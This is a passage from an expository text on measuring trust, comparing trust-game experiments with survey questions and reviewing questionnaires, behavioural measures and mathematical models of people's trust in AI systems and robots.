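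The finding about returns is stronger than the finding about sending. Seventy-one per cent of the senders sent all $15, so there was little variation for any question to predict. With only 93 senders in the comparison, trusting respondents could plausibly have sent anywhere from $1.80 less to $2.20 more than cautious ones. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledged this imprecision, but people who cite the study often forget it.

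The other game gives the result some support. An experimenter offered to put $10 in an envelope addressed to the student and drop it in a public place, and the student said how much this was worth to her. The experimenters then drew a random sum. If it was higher than her valuation, she received that sum, and if it was lower, they dropped the envelope, so she had no reason to misstate her valuation. A high valuation suggests that she expects a passer-by to post the envelope. Answers to the general trust question again had no significant relationship with behaviour, while past acts of trust had a modest one.

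Two attitude questions predicted trust in both games, and both were about strangers. Students who disagreed with the statement that you can't trust strangers any more sent about $2.21 more than those who agreed. Chance could produce a couple of significant results among twelve measures, but it is an unlikely explanation here because the two questions had similar content and predicted how much students sent to strangers but not to friends. The general trust question may have predicted behaviour poorly because it was too general.

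Sérgio Lazzarini and colleagues (2003) found the same overall pattern in Brazil, where answers to the general trust question were related to what receivers did but not to what senders did.

### A test on German households

Harvard undergraduates are an unusual group, so Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2002), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, tested whether the result would hold in the general population by adding a version of the trust game to a survey of German households in the summer of 2002. Interviewers visited 442 people, and 429 agreed to play. Each player started with 10 euros, and the experimenters doubled transfers in both directions. Players wrote their decisions in private and sealed them in an envelope before handing them to the interviewer.

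This time, attitudes predicted sending. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements: that in general one can trust people, that nowadays you can't rely on anybody, and that it is better to be careful before trusting strangers. A score based on the three correlated at .14 with the amount sent. Past acts, such as lending things to friends, again predicted sending better, with a correlation of .29. None of the survey measures significantly predicted how much receivers returned, so the German results seem to reverse the Harvard ones. Charles Bellemare and Sabine Kröger (2007) reported a pattern like the German one among Dutch households.

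On sending, the two studies disagree less than this suggests. Fehr and colleagues asked how far people agreed with separate statements, one of which was about strangers, instead of asking the general trust question, which forces a choice between trust and caution. Questions about strangers had also predicted sending at Harvard. The General Social Survey's questions about fairness and helpfulness, which Fehr and colleagues also used, narrowly failed to predict it. So in both countries, the best predictors of sending were past acts and questions that mentioned strangers.

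The studies still conflict over returns. At Harvard, people who thought well of others gave more back, but in Germany they did not.

### Beliefs and preferences

*Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales) explains much of the conflict by separating the sender's beliefs from her preferences. Her beliefs are what she expects the receiver to return. Her preferences include how much risk she is willing to take and how much she cares about what the receiver gets. Either can lead her to send money, but the general trust question mostly concerns beliefs.

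Two hypothetical senders, Ana and Beth, each start with 10 and send 5. Ana expects to get 8 back and end with 13. Beth expects to get nothing back and end with 5, but she is generous and likes the idea of a stranger getting 15. An experimenter would record the same amount of trust for both. In a survey, Ana would probably say that most people can be trusted, and Beth would probably say that you can't be too careful. A third sender, Carol, might share Ana's optimism but keep all 10 because she can't bear the risk of losing any of it. She would score as trusting in the survey but not in the game.

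To separate beliefs from preferences, Sapienza and colleagues used data from 502 MBA students at the University of Chicago. Each student received $50 and could send any part of it, in steps of $5, to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent. The students then predicted how much the receiver would return for every possible transfer, and could earn $10 for each prediction that came close. They also played as receivers with a different partner. Separate games measured their attitude to risk and their willingness to pay to benefit a group.

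Students' beliefs and preferences were both related to how much they sent. For every extra dollar students expected back from a transfer of $50, they sent about 15 cents more. Students also sent more if they were more tolerant of risk or more willing to cooperate in the group game. Those who said most people can be trusted sent about $2.50 more than the others, a marginally significant difference. When Sapienza and colleagues took students' expectations into account, the difference shrank to about $1.60 and was no longer significant. This is what we would expect if the survey question is related to sending mainly because it measures what people believe about others.

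Expected returns predicted how much students sent only when the question was about transfers of $20 or more. In this version of the game the receiver starts with nothing. If the sender gives away $10, she keeps $40 and the receiver gets $30, so she has more than the receiver even if he returns nothing. Sapienza and colleagues thought that transfers this small were closer to charity than to trust. Answers to the general trust question were related to expected returns only for transfers of $35 or more.

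The students' predictions also help explain the Harvard result about returns. Students who returned a lot expected others to do the same, and variation in one accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the other. They seem to have judged other people by themselves, so their answers to a survey question about other people also reflected something about themselves. This is reasonable for MBA students thinking about other MBA students. A German pensioner thinking about Germans in general has less reason to assume that they resemble her, which could be why attitudes did not predict returns in the household survey. Sapienza and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture that needed further testing.

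The Harvard and Chicago results on sending may not conflict. A difference of $2.50 is 5 per cent of the $50 the Chicago students received. The same percentage of $15 is 75 cents, well within the range consistent with the Harvard data. Glaeser and colleagues may have missed a small relationship because they had fewer than a hundred senders, most of whom sent everything.

Sapienza and colleagues went further and argued that only the belief counts as trust, so the best measure from the game is the return people expect on a large transfer. They took this view from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, one of the theorists who define trust in terms of probability. If trust also requires a willingness to be vulnerable, neither the survey question nor the game is enough to measure it. Carol would count as trusting on the survey even though she is unwilling to risk a cent, and Beth would count as trusting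 in the game even though she expects nothing from the receiver. Only Ana trusts the receiver by this definition, and both measures are needed to identify her.

### Altruism, risk and betrayal

The most obvious problem with treating the amount sent as trust is that some people, like Beth, send money out of generosity. James Cox (2004) addressed this by comparing the ordinary game with versions in which money could go in only one direction. If people send 4 when the receiver cannot return anything and 6 when the receiver can, the difference of 2 is a better estimate of trust than the full 6. Cox also used the comparison to study receivers, and concluded that they return money partly out of altruism and partly to repay the sender.

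Drucker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026. One finding held up and another did not, according to FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications. Comparing the versions is still a sensible way to separate trust from generosity, but experimenters cannot assume that it will produce the same result each time.

Attitudes to risk are harder to classify. Several experiments have found that cautious people send less, as in Chicago, though Daniel Houser and colleagues (2010) found that risk attitudes did not predict decisions in the game. Carol's fear of losing money distorts the game as a measure of her beliefs. But if trust is defined as a willingness to be vulnerable, her fear is part of why she does not trust the receiver, and removing it would change what the game measures.

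People may also care how they lose their money. A sender whose receiver keeps everything has lost 5, and another person has taken advantage of her. Betrayal aversion is a reluctance to take a risk when a person, rather than chance, would be responsible for the loss. Someone with this aversion might accept a lottery ticket with a 60 per cent chance of winning but refuse the same odds when a stranger decides the outcome. *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) examines this aversion, which is a financial example of Baier's point that people react differently to betrayal and to disappointment.

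Betrayal aversion and generosity would bias the trust game in opposite directions. A sender who dreads betrayal sends less than her beliefs alone would justify, and a generous one sends more. In a large group the two biases might roughly cancel out in the average, but the game would still rank individuals wrongly. It would place a generous sender who expects little back above someone who expects a good return but hates the idea of being cheated.

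### Who "most people" are

In Chen's terms, a person trusts a particular party to do a particular thing, but the general trust question specifies neither. If two respondents have the same opinions, one may still choose the trusting answer because she pictures her neighbours and colleagues, while the other chooses the cautious answer because he pictures strangers in a railway station.

Even two people with the same strangers in mind could give different answers and both be right, because others may not treat them equally well. In the Harvard game, senders whose fathers had graduated from college ended with $14.75 on average, compared with $9.29 for those whose fathers had not. Only about a tenth of the students were in the second group, so the exact figures are unreliable. But a student who has learned that people tend to treat her unfairly has good reason to say that you can't be too careful.

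The two answers are also compatible. Naef and Schupp (2009) argue in *Measuring Trust* that the question makes people choose between trust and caution when they could have both. A woman selling a used car may believe that nearly everyone who answers her advertisement is honest and still insist on seeing the money before she hands over the keys. She could truthfully give either answer.

The choice of question can change the results of international comparisons. Alan Miller and Tomoko Mitamura (2003) found that Japanese students appeared more trusting than American students on the general trust question. When they measured trust and caution separately, the Americans were both more trusting and more cautious. The general question had presumably counted the Americans' caution as distrust.

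Naef and Schupp found a hint of the same problem in a survey of students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Answers to the general trust question had a correlation of −.48 with agreeing that it is better to be cautious before trusting strangers, but only .22 with how much students trusted strangers on first meeting. The answers seem to have reflected the students' views on caution more closely than their trust in the strangers they met.

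### Asking about strangers

Naef and Schupp tried to fix the survey question and then tested the new version against behaviour in the trust game. Their scale has four items. Respondents say how far they agree that in general you can trust people, that nowadays you can't rely on anybody, and that it is better to be cautious before trusting strangers. They also say how much they trust strangers they meet for the first time. Naef and Schupp asked large samples of people in Germany these questions, along with others about friends, family and institutions. Statistically, the answers fell into three groups: trust in strangers, trust in people one knows, and trust in institutions such as courts and the police.

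They combined the survey with the version of the game that Fehr and colleagues had used. The table shows how each survey measure correlates with the amount people sent and with the average amount they expected to get back. The expected amounts come from about 250 people, compared with 950 to 1,660 for the amounts sent.

| Survey measure | Amount sent | Amount expected back |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | .12 | .23 |
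| Trust in people one knows | .01 | .11 |
| Trust in institutions | .02 | .15 |
| Past trusting acts | .16 | .18 |

Behaviour in the game was related to trust in strangers and to past acts, but not to trust in friends and family or in institutions. This makes sense, since the other player was a stranger. It also means we can learn little from the game about a patient's trust in her doctor of twenty years, or about affective trust generally, because two people who never meet can hardly form a bond.

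Naef and Schupp also checked how much irrelevant details affected each measure. Raising the starting sum from 10 to 100 euros made no difference to the share people sent in the game, but people reported slightly more trust on the survey scale when its items came late in the questionnaire. People who generally try to make a good impression also claimed more trust in strangers on the survey, with a correlation of .11. In the game, the correlation was .08 and not significant, so Naef and Schupp concluded that the game avoids this bias. However, the two correlations are too close to show much difference between the measures.

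Students sent 61 per cent of their money, compared with 50 per cent for other players, and differences in age, income and education explained only part of the gap. Experiments on students at Harvard or Chicago may therefore overstate how much strangers in general trust each other.

### Noise or different quantities

Even when the survey question matched the game, the correlation between trust in strangers and the amount sent was only .12. One explanation is that both measures are noisy. When Naef and Schupp repeated their survey items with 193 people after six weeks, the two sets of answers had a correlation of .48, which means many people's scores changed considerably in that time.

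The standard correction for measurement error divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the survey's reliability is .48 and the game has no noise, the corrected correlation is .12 / √.48, or about .17. If the game is as unstable as the survey, it is .12 / .48 = .25. The correction probably goes too far, since some people's trust may really have changed in six weeks. Noise could therefore reduce the observed correlation by half or more, but even without it the two measures would be far from interchangeable.

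The Harvard study suggests that behavioural measures are noisy too. Students' transfers in the trust game and their valuations of the dropped envelopes correlated at only .16, which could have been chance in a group of 97. Both were supposed to measure trust in other people with real money at stake, yet the correlation between them was no stronger than that between past lending habits and the amount sent. Some of this may reflect a real difference between trusting a fellow student you have just met and trusting whoever happens to walk through Harvard Square. But anyone who treats behaviour as the true measure of trust, and surveys as a poor substitute, has to explain why the two behaviours were so weakly related.

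The evidence that surveys and games measure different things comes mainly from studies that also recorded what people expected. In the German data, trust in strangers correlated .23 with expected returns and .12 with the amount sent. This pattern would be expected if the survey measures beliefs and the game measures both beliefs and preferences. But the sample was only about 250 people, so the true correlation with expected returns could be as low as .12. Fehr and colleagues had earlier reported that survey statements about trusting people no longer significantly predicted sending after controlling for expectations. But the relationship shrank by only about a fifth, and it had barely been significant to begin with. The Chicago experiment provides stronger evidence because it measured beliefs, risk and generosity separately in the same people and found that all three were related to sending.

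Both explanations seem partly right. Even perfect measures would disagree about Beth and Carol because beliefs and preferences are different things, while noise explains why surveys and games often disagree about other people. The failure of the general trust question at Harvard fits either explanation, since the question was vague and the sample was small. The German finding that trust in institutions is unrelated to sending money to a stranger is harder to attribute to noise, because Naef and Schupp measured trust in institutions with ten items that gave consistent answers.

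Past acts, such as lending, were the most consistent survey predictor of sending, both at Harvard and in the German studies, and Glaeser and colleagues recommended asking about them. But these acts may not measure trust alone. In the first German study, they still predicted sending after Fehr and colleagues accounted for what people expected to get back. Fehr and colleagues suggested that people who lend often might be trusting by habit or simply more altruistic. A student who lends out her bicycle may be sure that her friend will bring it back, or may not much mind if he doesn't.

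## Measuring people's trust in AI systems

Researchers measure trust in AI as they measure trust between people, by asking questions and by recording what people do. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Engineers wrote the most popular questionnaire, independently of McAllister's work and the economists' surveys, to find out whether operators trusted their machines. Researchers have since adapted it to chatbots and self-driving cars, often just by replacing "system" with "AI".

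### Questionnaires made for machines

Engineers became interested in trust partly because of accidents. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust is also a problem, because operators may refuse to use automation that would have helped them.

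The best-known questionnaire came out of work for the US Air Force, described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the scale in 2000. According to the abstract of *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems*, they were dissatisfied with earlier questionnaires because these were not derived from data and did not separate trust from distrust. They tested words that people might associate with trust or distrust, grouped the words statistically, and wrote 12 statements based on the groups. Users rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system".

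The scale is more popular than its testing justifies. An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) notes that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. A study, *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings.

Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published a rival questionnaire in the same year, 2000, with both cognitive and affective parts. According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, an entry in a catalogue of research methods, the affective parts were the strongest indicators of trust, though nobody had yet reported a full validation. This is an odd result for a computer system of that time, and it suggests that emotional trust in machines predates chatbots.

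Lee and See proposed a theory of what such questionnaires measure. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that person is uncertain and vulnerable, and they treat reliance as a behaviour. They also adapted the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman thought made people trustworthy into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody developed it). A patient can ask whether her surgeon wishes her well, but for a machine Lee and See ask instead what its makers built it to do.

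Questionnaires about machines therefore focus more on whether the machine works as expected and less on the user's relationship with it. But they still use moral language. For example, the Jian scale includes a statement that the system has integrity, and users have to decide for themselves what integrity means for an autopilot.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two are opposite ends of one dimension. Most researchers therefore reverse-score the scale's five negative items and average all 12 items into a single score. But the correlations came from a study of words, so they may show only that people use "trust" and "distrust" as opposites. People could still have some of both towards the same machine.

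Scharowski and colleagues tested the single score on 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI performed badly in one of them. The bad chatbot's output included the claims that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The bad car did not appear to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Scores on the scale differed clearly between good and bad systems. On the seven positive items, the accurate chatbot averaged 4.57 out of 7 and the inaccurate one 2.00.

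A one-factor model fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although it did not meet one of the researchers' criteria for a good fit. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. This probably overstates how closely they are opposed, because the calculation pooled good and bad systems, and a chatbot that gets everything wrong will both lower trust and raise distrust. Positive feelings also correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17).

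Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. They give the example of someone who happily lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks every scientific reference it gives. She has good reasons for both trust and distrust, but a single score would put her near the middle of the scale, along with someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. A simpler description, using Chen's scheme, is that she trusts the chatbot with poems but not with references. If that is right, asking about each task separately would be more informative than asking about trust and distrust.

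The two factors may also come from how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive, and some people misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which alone can produce two factors. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, as do McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. McGrath's team also found two factors but, unlike Scharowski's, considers a single score good enough because answers to the 12 items are consistent with one another. The team also shortened the scale to three positive statements: that the user is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable and that she can trust it.

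The short version is convenient for measuring trust repeatedly while someone works. Its scores changed in response to unfair systems as well as incompetent ones, even though none of its three statements mentions fairness. But it cannot detect when someone trusts a chatbot's poems and distrusts its references. It is still unclear whether distrust is a separate attitude from trust. A study that worded half the distrust items positively would help separate the attitude from the effect of negative wording.

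### Cognitive and affective trust in a machine

Researchers commonly start by dividing trust in AI into cognitive and affective trust, following Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's 2020 review of research on the subject. They still disagree about how to separate the two. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) describes two research teams that measured users' beliefs about an AI's benevolence and integrity. One team counted these beliefs as affective trust and the other as cognitive trust.

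Shang and colleagues built a new trust scale from pairs of opposite adjectives. They took 56 adjectives from earlier work on trust, including McAllister's, and reduced them to 33 pairs. They asked people recruited online to imagine dealing with a human or an AI agent, such as a study tutor or a self-driving taxi, and to rate the agent on each pair. After excluding careless answers, they had 151 participants, who each rated two agents.

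The answers formed two factors. Eighteen pairs measure cognitive trust, including incompetent–competent, unpredictable–predictable and dishonest–honest. Nine measure affective trust, including apathetic–empathetic, ignoring–caring and rude–cordial. The factors correlated at .78, about the same as the corrected correlation of .77 that Legood and colleagues found for trust in leaders.

The researchers removed six pairs because they did not belong clearly to either factor, including malicious–benevolent, harmful–well-intentioned and insincere–sincere. These three most directly concern goodwill, which some philosophers consider the core of trust. Without them, the affective scale still covers whether the agent is caring and altruistic, but much of it concerns manners. Someone with no interest in anyone's welfare could still score highly on being cordial, patient and responsive.

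Two further studies used conversations written by ChatGPT. In the first, 44 people read two chatbots' replies to a lonely user, with one chatbot's replies designed to inspire more affective trust than the other's. The warmer replies raised affective trust by 0.95 points on a 7-point scale and cognitive trust by 0.80 points. So a high cognitive trust score does not mean that users have evidence of the chatbot's competence.

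In the second study, 168 people read chatbot conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict, in versions that varied warmth and competence independently. Warmth raised people's overall trust considerably when the chatbot seemed incompetent, but made little difference when it seemed competent. Warmth also made up for poor work in the first experiment with the fictional Peter, though not when workers thought of real colleagues.

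Two newer scales measure trust in generative AI specifically, and they give different results on how distinct the two kinds of trust are. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) adapts McAllister's two kinds to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed 1,000 Americans and analysed the answers of the 521 who had used such models. Their final questionnaire has three items on "closeness" and three on "reliance". The two factors had a correlation of .77 in a first analysis and .94 in a second, which used other respondents and two fewer items. At .94, the factors are almost indistinguishable. Some statistical criteria had favoured a single factor from the start, and the researchers kept two mainly because theory and earlier research suggested them.

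Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed people in China and the United States to develop a trust scale (1,546 people) and test it (another 1,426). They found four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Affective and competence trust correlated at .59.

| Scale | A cognitive item | An affective item | Correlation between the two kinds |
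|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Incompetent–competent | Apathetic–empathetic | .78 |
| De Duro and colleagues | Relying on the models at work | Dismay at being without them | .77, then .94 |
| Sun and colleagues | "The AI is reliable" | "AI is my close friend" | .59 |

The differences probably come more from the questionnaire items than from the people answering them. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is competent may well call it responsive too, but would need a much stronger bond to call it a close friend. The more intimate the affective items are, then, the weaker their correlation with cognitive trust should be. De Duro and colleagues' items have a different problem, because one of their closeness items is about investing plenty of time in writing better prompts, which could describe a diligent programmer as easily as a fond user.

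People's beliefs about an AI's benevolence and integrity are also hard to separate. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treated the two as distinct, but *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of .97 between them in a questionnaire about AI. The researchers merged them into a single factor called human-like trust, alongside a second factor for functionality. People seem to find it harder to imagine a kind chatbot that breaks promises than a kind friend who does.

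### When the care may not be returned

McAllister's affective items describe a mutual relationship. One is about a sense of loss that both people would feel, but nobody knows whether a chatbot would miss a user. De Duro and colleagues' item about dismay covers only the user's feelings, so a person could agree with it for the same reason they would be dismayed to lose their phone.

Sun and colleagues' scale includes items that attribute concern or wants to the AI. One of their affective items is "My needs and desires are very important to AI", and another item, which they count under benevolence and integrity, is that the AI "would want to listen". A user who enjoys talking to a chatbot but believes it has no wants should reject both items, so she would score lower than an equally attached user who believes it can want things.

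People who felt close to the AI also tended to agree that their needs were important to it. The item about needs loaded on the affective factor almost as strongly as the item about a close friend. The numbers don't show whether these respondents believed that the AI cared about them or were speaking loosely, as people do when they say their car hates cold mornings.

The distinction matters because trust is supposed to involve expecting the other party to act well towards you. A patient's bond with her doctor of twenty years counts as trust because it comes with that expectation, and his care for her is a reason for it. If a user feels a bond with a chatbot but thinks it cares about nothing, the bond gives her no such reason. She may be fond of it as a child is fond of a stuffed rabbit. We would need to know what she expects the chatbot to do before calling her feeling affective trust, and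 few of the affective items measure that.

Lee and See's idea of purpose offers one way to interpret questions about whether a chatbot cares. A user can reasonably think that the people who built a chatbot intended it to help her, and trust it for that reason. But then she should answer those questions with the company in mind, and a company's intentions are not what most people mean by a friend's concern. Sun and colleagues' item about confiding in an AI that will not discuss one's concerns with others has a similar problem, because the answer depends on a friend's loyalty in one case and on who can read the stored conversations in the other.

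### What people do with an AI's advice

Behavioural measures record only what people do, so they avoid questions about caring. The simplest is the rate of following advice, which is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's. If a loan officer sees an AI's recommendations for 50 applications and her final decision matches the AI's in 40 of them, her rate is 40 / 50, or 80 per cent.

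This rate may overstate her trust, because she might have made most of those decisions anyway. To find out, experimenters can ask for her own decision before they show her the AI's. If she already agreed with the AI in 35 of the 50 cases, she would have scored 70 per cent without looking at its recommendations. The switching rate corrects for this by counting only the disagreements. She disagreed with the AI in 15 cases and changed her mind in 5, so her switching rate is 5 / 15, or 33 per cent. However, someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, and outside experiments few people make their own decision before seeing the AI's.

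When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first values a flat at 100 thousand euros, the AI advises 140 and the person settles on 120, the weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20 / 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. With a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final estimate of 103, the weight is 3. Researchers often drop such cases or cap the values at 0 and 1. Averages can also hide differences between people. If half a group ignores the advice and the other half adopts it completely, the average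 is 0.5, the same as if everybody had moved halfway toward it.

A more basic difficulty is that weight of advice also depends on how accurate a person thinks her own estimates are. Suppose that her estimates are typically off by 20 and the AI's by 10, that their errors are independent, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate way to combine the two estimates gives the AI a weight of 20² / (20² + 10²) = 400 / 500 = 0.8. An expert whose own errors are typically 10 should give the same AI a weight of 0.5. The two people may have the same opinion of the AI, but the expert would look much less trusting by this measure.

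Frequency of checking is the share of outputs that a person verifies, and less checking suggests more trust. A translator who compares 6 of 30 machine-translated passages with the original checks 20 per cent of them. But the share also depends on how much effort checking takes. She will check more passages if the original is on the same screen than if she has to fetch it from an archive.

Experimenters can measure willingness to delegate as the share of tasks a person hands over before she sees what the AI will do with them. They can also measure it as the most she would pay to delegate a task. Suppose she earns €10 for each correct answer and expects to be right 60 per cent of the time, so answering for herself is worth €6 on average. If she would pay up to €3 to let the AI answer instead, she must think it is right about 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. This assumes that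 she cares only about average earnings. If she dislikes risk or is tired of the task, the price no longer reflects only how accurate she thinks the AI is.

Of these measures, delegation is closest to the trust game, because the person gives up control before learning the outcome. It also shares the trust game's weakness of mixing what people believe with what they want.

### Comparing answers with use

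Most of the evidence that trust questionnaires predict behaviour concerns people's intentions or what they say they do. McGrath and colleagues asked participants to read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a medical app, then fill in the Jian scale and say whether they would follow the system's recommendations. A statistical model that included trust explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in these intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor in the first study.

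That relationship is far stronger than the one economists found between survey answers and the trust game, and much of its strength probably comes from the method. Participants who have just said they are confident in an imaginary assistant would contradict themselves if they refused its imaginary advice a minute later. McGrath and colleagues note that people do not always act on their intentions, and they call for tests against actual behaviour.

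Sun and colleagues asked respondents how often they used the most popular generative AI tools. Trust correlated at .44 with this frequency, so the two shared about 19 per cent of their variation, and at .59 with how important people said AI was in their daily lives. All these answers came from the same questionnaire, and an AI company's records of actual use might show a different correlation between trust and use.

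Some questionnaires also count use as a sign of trust. In De Duro and colleagues' survey, people who had never used a language model averaged 7.42 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 14.55 for users. The items ask about spending time on prompts and relying on the models at work, and someone who has never used one can hardly agree with them, however much they trust it. So the gap is weak evidence that experience increases trust or that trust increases use.

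*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which participants rated AI answers on believability, accuracy, trustworthiness, bias and completeness. It also treats willingness to share an answer with a friend as a behavioural sign of trust. Willingness to share is closer to an action than a rating is, though people also share answers because they are funny or obviously wrong.

People's trust in other people is only weakly related to their trust in AI. Sun and colleagues combined responses to the statement "Most people can be trusted" and a similar one about strangers, and found a correlation of only .12 with trust in AI. McGrath and colleagues likewise found that people who generally trust others mostly didn't place more trust in the AI systems they read about, whereas people who generally trust machines usually trusted them more. National surveys of trust between people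 are therefore a poor guide to how a country will receive AI.

### Using AI without trusting it

Population surveys show that people's use of AI can differ widely from their stated trust in it. The largest recent example is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Its researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66 per cent of them used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it.

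Since 66 per cent of people used AI regularly and only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The share is higher if some people trusted AI but did not use it regularly.

*The Australian Story* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of Australians use AI regularly and 65 per cent expect benefits from it, but their trust in it is low. Only 30 per cent think the benefits outweigh the risks, the lowest figure of any country in the study, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

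Part of the gap may come from how the questions are worded. Like the general trust question, a question about trusting "AI systems" does not say which systems or what for. A woman might say that she distrusts AI, thinking of facial recognition, and that she uses it, thinking of the program that tidies up her emails, without contradicting herself.

But the study also found reliance that is hard to explain in this way. The New Times reports that 66 per cent rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent make mistakes in their work because of AI. An observer who recorded only how often these people checked AI output would conclude that most of them trusted AI a great deal.

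People can rely on an AI they don't trust because they have no alternative, like the patient on the remote island. A customer whose bank has replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot will use the chatbot, and the bank's records will show steady use whether or not she trusts it. People also need less confidence in an AI when the stakes are low, as when they ask for a pasta recipe and a mistake would only spoil a meal. Time pressure can also lead people to rely on an AI they doubt. An employee who has to summarise forty reports by five o'clock may send the AI's summaries even if he suspects a few are wrong, because checking them would take until midnight.

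People can also trust an AI without relying on it. A professional translator may think an AI translates very well and still prefer her own version, because she is better at it or enjoys the work. In a study that measured weight of advice, she would score near 0. Liability can keep people from acting on their trust too. Suppose a radiologist has seen an AI find tumours correctly for years and would let it read her own mother's scan. She still examines every image herself, because she has to sign the report and a court would hold her responsible for a missed tumour. Her rate of checking is the same as that of a colleague who thinks the AI is useless.

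## Mathematical models of trust and their use in robot rewards

A robot cannot ask the person it works with to fill in a questionnaire every few minutes, and her behaviour may not reliably show how much she trusts it. Engineers have therefore written formulas that use a machine's past performance to predict how much a person trusts it, and robots can use these predictions to plan. Some researchers have also included trust in the robot's reward function. The simplest formulas come from sociology and describe trust between people.

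### Trust as a bet

In *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988), Diego Gambetta treated trust as a probability that has to reach some threshold. Melvin Chen describes Gambetta's scale as running from 0 for complete distrust to 1 for complete trust, with 0.5 for uncertainty.

James Coleman, another sociologist, gave a way to calculate the threshold in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) by treating trust as a bet. The person who trusts gains G if the other party performs and loses L if he doesn't, and p is the chance that he performs. The bet pays on average when the expected gain, pG, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)L. Rearranged, this gives

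p / (1 − p) > L / G

Suppose an acquaintance asks a woman for €30 and promises to pay back €40 next week. She stands to lose €30 and gain €10, so L / G is 3 and p must exceed 0.75. If she puts the probability that he will repay her at 0.8, her expected gain is €8 and her expected loss is €6, so she should lend him the money. At 0.7, the figures are €7 and €9, so she should refuse.

The formula is a reasonable sketch of cognitive trust, but it leaves out affective trust. The probability p is a judgement about reliability, which a good track record can raise, and the ratio L / G explains why she might trust the same man with €30 but not with her house keys. If the borrower were her brother, she might lend him the money at much worse odds because of the bond between them. Under the formula, this would be a mistake unless she counted helping him as part of her gain. The formula also leaves out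 betrayal aversion, since losing €30 to a cheat counts the same as losing it to bad luck.

Coleman's rule can also count reliance as trust. The patient on the remote island has almost nothing to lose by letting the careless surgeon operate, so L is close to zero and she should take the bet even if his chances of success are poor. She would be right to let him operate, but she would be relying on him without trusting him.

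### Counting successes and failures

To use Coleman's rule, a person needs a value for p, which she can get from experience. The Beta reputation model, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, estimates p by counting successes and failures. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, both start at 1, which represents having no evidence either way. Each success adds 1 to *a*, each failure adds 1 to *b*, and expected trust is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The table shows an example in which a person sees a robot succeed three times and then fail.

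| Event | a | b | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Success | 2 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Success | 3 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Success | 4 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Failure | 4 | 2 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

The failure takes her trust back to where it was after the first success. A fourth success would have raised it only to 0.83.

The model is named after the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates. A person with counts of 40 successes and 20 failures has the same expected trust, 0.67, as a person with counts of 4 and 2, but one more failure lowers the first person's trust to 0.66 and the second's to 0.57. This fits the finding that people's trust in a machine becomes more stable as they get used to it.

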